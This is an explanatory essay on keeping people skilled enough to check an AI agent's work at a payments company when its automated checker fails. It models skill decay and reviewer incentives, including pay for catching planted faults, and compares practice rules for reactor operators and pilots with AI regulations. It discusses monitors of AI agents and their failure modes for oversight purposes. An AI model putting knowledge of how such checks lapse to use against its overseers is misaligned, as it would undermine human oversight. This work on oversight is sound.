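Suppose reviewers need a skill level of 1 to meet the standard and lose 10 percent of their skill each period. The checker fails today and the company starts training at once, but the training won't help until four periods from now. The reviewers must therefore make today's decision and the next three with the skill they already have.

If they start at exactly 1, their skill falls to 0.90, 0.81 and then 0.729, so they meet the standard only today. To have a skill level of 1 at the last of the four decisions, they must start at

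1 / 0.9³ = 1.372.

Their skill then falls to 1.235, 1.111 and 1.000, and the new training takes effect in time for the fifth decision. In general, if a share q of skill survives each period and training takes L periods to take effect, the company has to start with q^−(L−1) times the required level.

| Periods until training helps | 5% lost per period | 10% lost per period | 20% lost per period |
|---|---|---|---|
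| 2 | 1.05 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 1.37 | 1.95 |
| 7 | 1.36 | 1.88 | 3.81 |

Gan and Gan chose the 10 percent loss only for illustration. As a monthly rate, it happens to match Tatel's estimate that people lose half their training gain in accuracy after about 6.5 months. But that estimate comes mostly from physical tasks and uses a different measure of skill, so the match does not show that reviewers lose 10 percent a month.

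The reserve can be stated as a detection rate. If the payments company wants its reviewers to catch at least half of all faults throughout the four decisions, while falsely flagging 5 percent of sound changes, they have to be able to catch about 60 percent when the outage begins. The company can test for that with planted faults.

Help arranged before the checker fails reduces the skill a company needs at the outset. If a new colleague who adds 0.2 units of skill is due to start two periods after the failure, the company needs 1.125 units instead of 1.372. Reviewers may also regain skill by working without the checker, if they find out which of their decisions were wrong. A promise to start training after the outage begins doesn't reduce the requirement.

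Average uptime is a poor guide to how much skill to keep. A checker that is down for one day each working week and one that is down for ten weeks in a row each year are both available about 80 percent of the time. The company could retrain people during the ten-week outage, but a one-day outage would end before any training helped.

### Getting through an outage with less skill

The payments company can't pause its whole service for long, but it can delay the riskiest decisions. Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends stronger safeguards for actions that have high stakes or are hard to reverse, such as financial transfers. While the checker is down, the company could hold changes to the payment code and let through wording changes to its help pages.

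The company could also ask reviewers to flag anything slightly suspicious. In Gan and Gan's simulation, raising the false-alarm rate from 5 to 20 percent increases detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 to 50.6 percent for the organisation with the strongest checker, without any extra skill. A reviewer who sees 200 changes a day would then raise about 40 false alarms instead of 10. The company would need enough people to investigate them, which would probably be easier to sustain for a few days than for a few months.

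The company could also keep its old checker as a backup when it buys a better one. If the old checker is as good as the weakest one in the simulation, switching to it would raise detection at the start of an outage from 21.5 percent to about 53 percent. This works only if the two checkers do not fail together, as they might if they run on the same server or if neither has been tested on a new kind of code. A reliable backup also gives the company less reason to maintain its reviewers' skill, so an outage that affected both checkers would be worse.

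Partnership on AI describes a related safeguard in which software monitors an agent as it works and either stops it or calls a person. The organization warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm operators or miss critical failures.

### Paying people to look carefully

A skilled reviewer may stop looking carefully if almost every change is sound. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the school's online publication, Knowledge at Wharton, they found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A company might therefore have good reason to delay a better AI system, do without human checks and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

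Yin, Su and Li (2026) analyse the problem mathematically in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. To illustrate the mechanism, suppose that checking a change properly takes a reviewer effort worth $1 and always reveals any fault, and that the company pays her a bonus for every decision that proves correct. If she approves everything without looking, she still earns the bonus on every sound change. Checking earns her an extra bonus only on the share of changes that are faulty, p, so the bonus must be at least $1/p to make checking worthwhile for her.

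If 1 percent of changes are faulty, the bonus must be $100 per change. If one in 50,000 is faulty, the bonus must be $50,000 per change, or about $10 million a day for 200 changes.

Yin and colleagues prove that no payment rule based only on accuracy fully avoids this problem if the employer can't take money away from the worker. But the cost may grow far more slowly under a better rule. For a worker who cares only about average pay, their lower bound on the cost of rules in general grows with the logarithm of 1/p, so it rises by a factor of only about 2.3 between one fault in 100 and one in 50,000. They don't prove that any rule costs this little.

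Their solution is to plant errors and pay reviewers for catching them. If the company plants faults in 2 percent of changes, the reviewer sees about four a day. A bonus of slightly more than $50 for each one she catches makes checking worth her while and costs the company about $200 a day, however rarely the agent itself fails. The scheme works only if she cannot tell planted faults from real ones. The company would also have to penalise false alarms, since a reviewer who flagged every change would collect every bonus.

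These models assume people check only for money. The radiologists in the mammogram study still caught most of the rare cancers, presumably in part because they cared about their patients. Professional pride or fear of blame could also make reviewers more careful than the models predict. But a reviewer who overestimates the agent may check even less. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) examines how such misjudgements affect workers' effort, and whether they prevent a better AI system from producing better results overall.

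### Skill that workers can take elsewhere

The company has to maintain its reviewers' skill as well as motivate them to use it. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) models a firm that decides how much to involve a worker in a task that AI normally does better. Involving her lowers output today but keeps her able to take over later. The model separates the AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions).

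In Singh and colleagues' model, when workers can't change employers, a firm that expects its AI to become more reliable invests less in their skills because it will need them less often. Expecting the AI to become more capable doesn't change how much the firm invests. Gan and Gan reach the opposite conclusion about capability because their reviewers contribute while the checker is working, whereas the later output of Singh and colleagues' worker depends on her skill only when the AI fails. Gan and Gan's model is therefore closer to the payments company if its reviewers examine each change, but Singh and colleagues' model fits better if they only wait for the checker to break down.

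Greater reliability also makes skill harder to maintain. In that model, workers must take part in a share of the work equal to

γ / (φπ + γ)

to keep their skill constant, where π is how often the AI fails, γ is how fast unused skill erodes and φ is how fast people learn. With the values that Singh and colleagues use in an example (γ = 0.3 and φ = 0.5), the share is 57 percent if the AI fails 45 percent of the time and 98 percent if it fails 1 percent of the time.

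The increase depends on assuming that people learn little from an AI that never fails. In one of the other learning patterns Singh and colleagues consider, people learn in proportion to how often the AI works, and the required share is about 38 percent at any failure rate. The payments company would need to know how much its reviewers learn from working alongside a good checker, but neither model estimates this from data.

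A firm with a captive workforce gives the most practice to its least skilled workers, because they are the cheapest to bring up to an adequate level. This policy makes sense if the firm needs many people who can do routine work by hand. It would be a poor one for incident response, where the payments company may depend on its best responder to diagnose a new kind of failure.

The result can change when workers are free to leave. Workers prefer jobs that build their skills, so firms may compete for them by offering practice, especially to the more skilled. But if workers give little weight to practice when choosing a job, firms provide less of it than they would if workers couldn't leave, because workers may take their skills to a competitor. One firm may even train people while another hires from the same pool. A legal minimum amount of practice would make it harder for firms to save money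 this way, which is one argument for having one.

### Floors for reactor operators and pilots

The federal regulation *Conditions of licenses* (eCFR) requires US reactor operators to work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts each quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 hours under supervision, including a full tour of the plant and shift handovers, before resuming the role.

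Most of those shifts will be uneventful, so the rules also require practice for emergencies. The requalification rules in eCFR list 27 kinds of operation and malfunction. Operators practise 12 of them every year, including a loss of coolant and a loss of electrical power. They practise the rest every two years, including failed nuclear instruments and the malfunction of an automatic control system. They can use a simulator for this practice. A plant can replace the list with another training programme if the NRC approves it. Every operator also has to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification cycle, which lasts up to two years.

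The minimum practice requirement for US airline pilots is much simpler. eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires three takeoffs and landings in the same type of aircraft within the previous 90 days, and an approved simulator counts. A pilot who falls short has to make three more takeoffs and landings under the supervision of a check pilot, including a takeoff with a simulated engine failure. This rule does not require pilots who stay current to practice for an engine failure, although other training rules apply.

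The airline rule does not set how much of a flight pilots must fly by hand. The pilots Casner and colleagues tested had presumably met a similar requirement, yet nearly all made significant navigation errors. Three landings in 90 days give pilots no practice at keeping track of a route without the flight computer.

In 2013 the FAA encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. It estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time in flight, according to AIN's *DOT IG Stresses Manual Flying Skills Pilot Monitoring* (2016). The DOT Office of Inspector General's audit, *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), concluded that the agency lacked a sufficient process for assessing manual flying skills or pilots' ability to monitor automation. Gan and Gan add that the FAA was not well placed to find out how often pilots flew manually. Without that information, it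 could not tell whether its advice had any effect.

### What AI rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act requires competence but sets no minimum amount of practice. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gan and Gan point out that the Act does not specify how to verify these people's competence for periods when an automated component is unavailable.

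These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 The National Law Review reported that an amending law had moved the start date for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other safety laws already regulate. The duties might not cover the payments company's agent at all, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and recruitment but not software maintenance in general.

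"Effective" oversight could also mean several things. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between taking over when an AI system fails, detecting its errors, and working with it to get better results than either the person or the system could alone. An overseer might be good at one of these and poor at another. They warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real means of doing so. An employer that relied on a three-year-old certificate could create a similar illusion of competence.

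State laws in the US focus on the developers of the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework covering how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents. They must also report such incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also requires incident reports. These reports could reveal slow responses, but neither law requires anyone to rehearse responding to an incident.

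Developers' safety frameworks mainly specify which safeguards each dangerous ability requires. In the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to run exercises for incidents such as model theft. It gave no minimum frequency, and it has since rewritten the policy. OpenAI listed no drills among the changes it published after the Hugging Face breach.

| Rule or plan | Competence | Exercises | Test of performance without normal automation |
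|---|---|---|---|
| US reactor operator rules | Required | Required every one or two years | Annual operating test, which can include failed systems |
| US airline rule on recent experience | Covered by other rules | Takeoffs and landings only | None for pilots who stay current |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Required | Not specified | Not specified |
| California and New York laws | Not specified for responders | Not specified | Not specified |
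| OpenAI's changes after the breach | Not specified | None listed | None listed |

Gan and Gan suggest that organisations could adapt the reactor rules for people who check AI. Reviewers would do a minimum amount of checking without the automated checker, take regular unaided tests on cases with known answers, and return to checking under supervision if they fell below the minimum. The organisation would derive that minimum from the share of errors it needs to detect, instead of picking a number of hours.

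### The case against practice floors

The most obvious objection is cost. Suppose a reviewer handles 200 changes a day with the checker and 50 without it. If she worked unaided for seven days a quarter, the same as the minimum number of 8-hour shifts for a reactor operator, she would review 1,050 fewer changes out of about 12,600, so the company would need roughly one extra reviewer for every 11 it has now. The practice need not let more faults through, because the company can run the checker after she records her own verdict. A doctor who practises without AI has no such backup once the examination is over.

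People can also meet a minimum practice requirement without learning anything. A reviewer who is behind on her quota of unaided reviews on the last day of the quarter could approve 50 changes after a glance at each. Gan and Gan warn that counting course hours or human clicks does not show that anyone has gained skill. The requirement may do harm if managers take a completed quota as proof that reviewers are ready and stop testing them.

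A minimum practice requirement may call for the wrong kind of practice. Engineers have studied nuclear reactors for decades, so regulators can list the malfunctions that operators should rehearse. A similar list for AI agents would soon be out of date, and people could meet the requirement by practising for failures that no longer matter.

A rule for one role also doesn't protect the others. Gan and Gan report that ICLR, a large AI research conference, more than doubled its number of listed reviewers between 2024 and 2025, while submissions rose by 60 percent. The number of area chairs, who weigh the reviews and help decide which papers to accept, rose by only 32 percent, so each had more papers to handle. Similarly, the payments company could have plenty of well-practised reviewers and still depend on one person who knows how to withdraw the agent's passwords.

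Minimum practice requirements can also leave a small team short of people. If the company has three responders and one returns from four months' leave without enough recent practice, the other two have to cover every night and weekend until she requalifies. The reactor rules limit this problem by letting operators return after 40 supervised hours, but a supervisor has to be available for that week.

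The evidence for any particular minimum is also weak. The regulations do not link seven shifts or three landings to a measured level of skill, so a minimum could be too low to protect anyone, or so high that the company would do better to spend the money on a second checker.

An employer could avoid much of this by requiring a test result instead of hours. Reviewers who passed an unaided test would need no compulsory practice, and those who failed would get more. But a test precise enough to replace minimum hours would have to be large. On a test of 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, a reviewer who appears to catch half the faults at a 5 percent false-alarm rate could really catch anywhere from about 31 to 69 percent at that rate. Such a test could show that she is far below the standard, but it could not detect a loss of skill as small as the one in a single period of Gan and Gan's simulation.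 To notice a gradual decline, the employer would have to combine results from many reviewers or wait longer between tests, and would meanwhile still need a record of how much each reviewer had practised.
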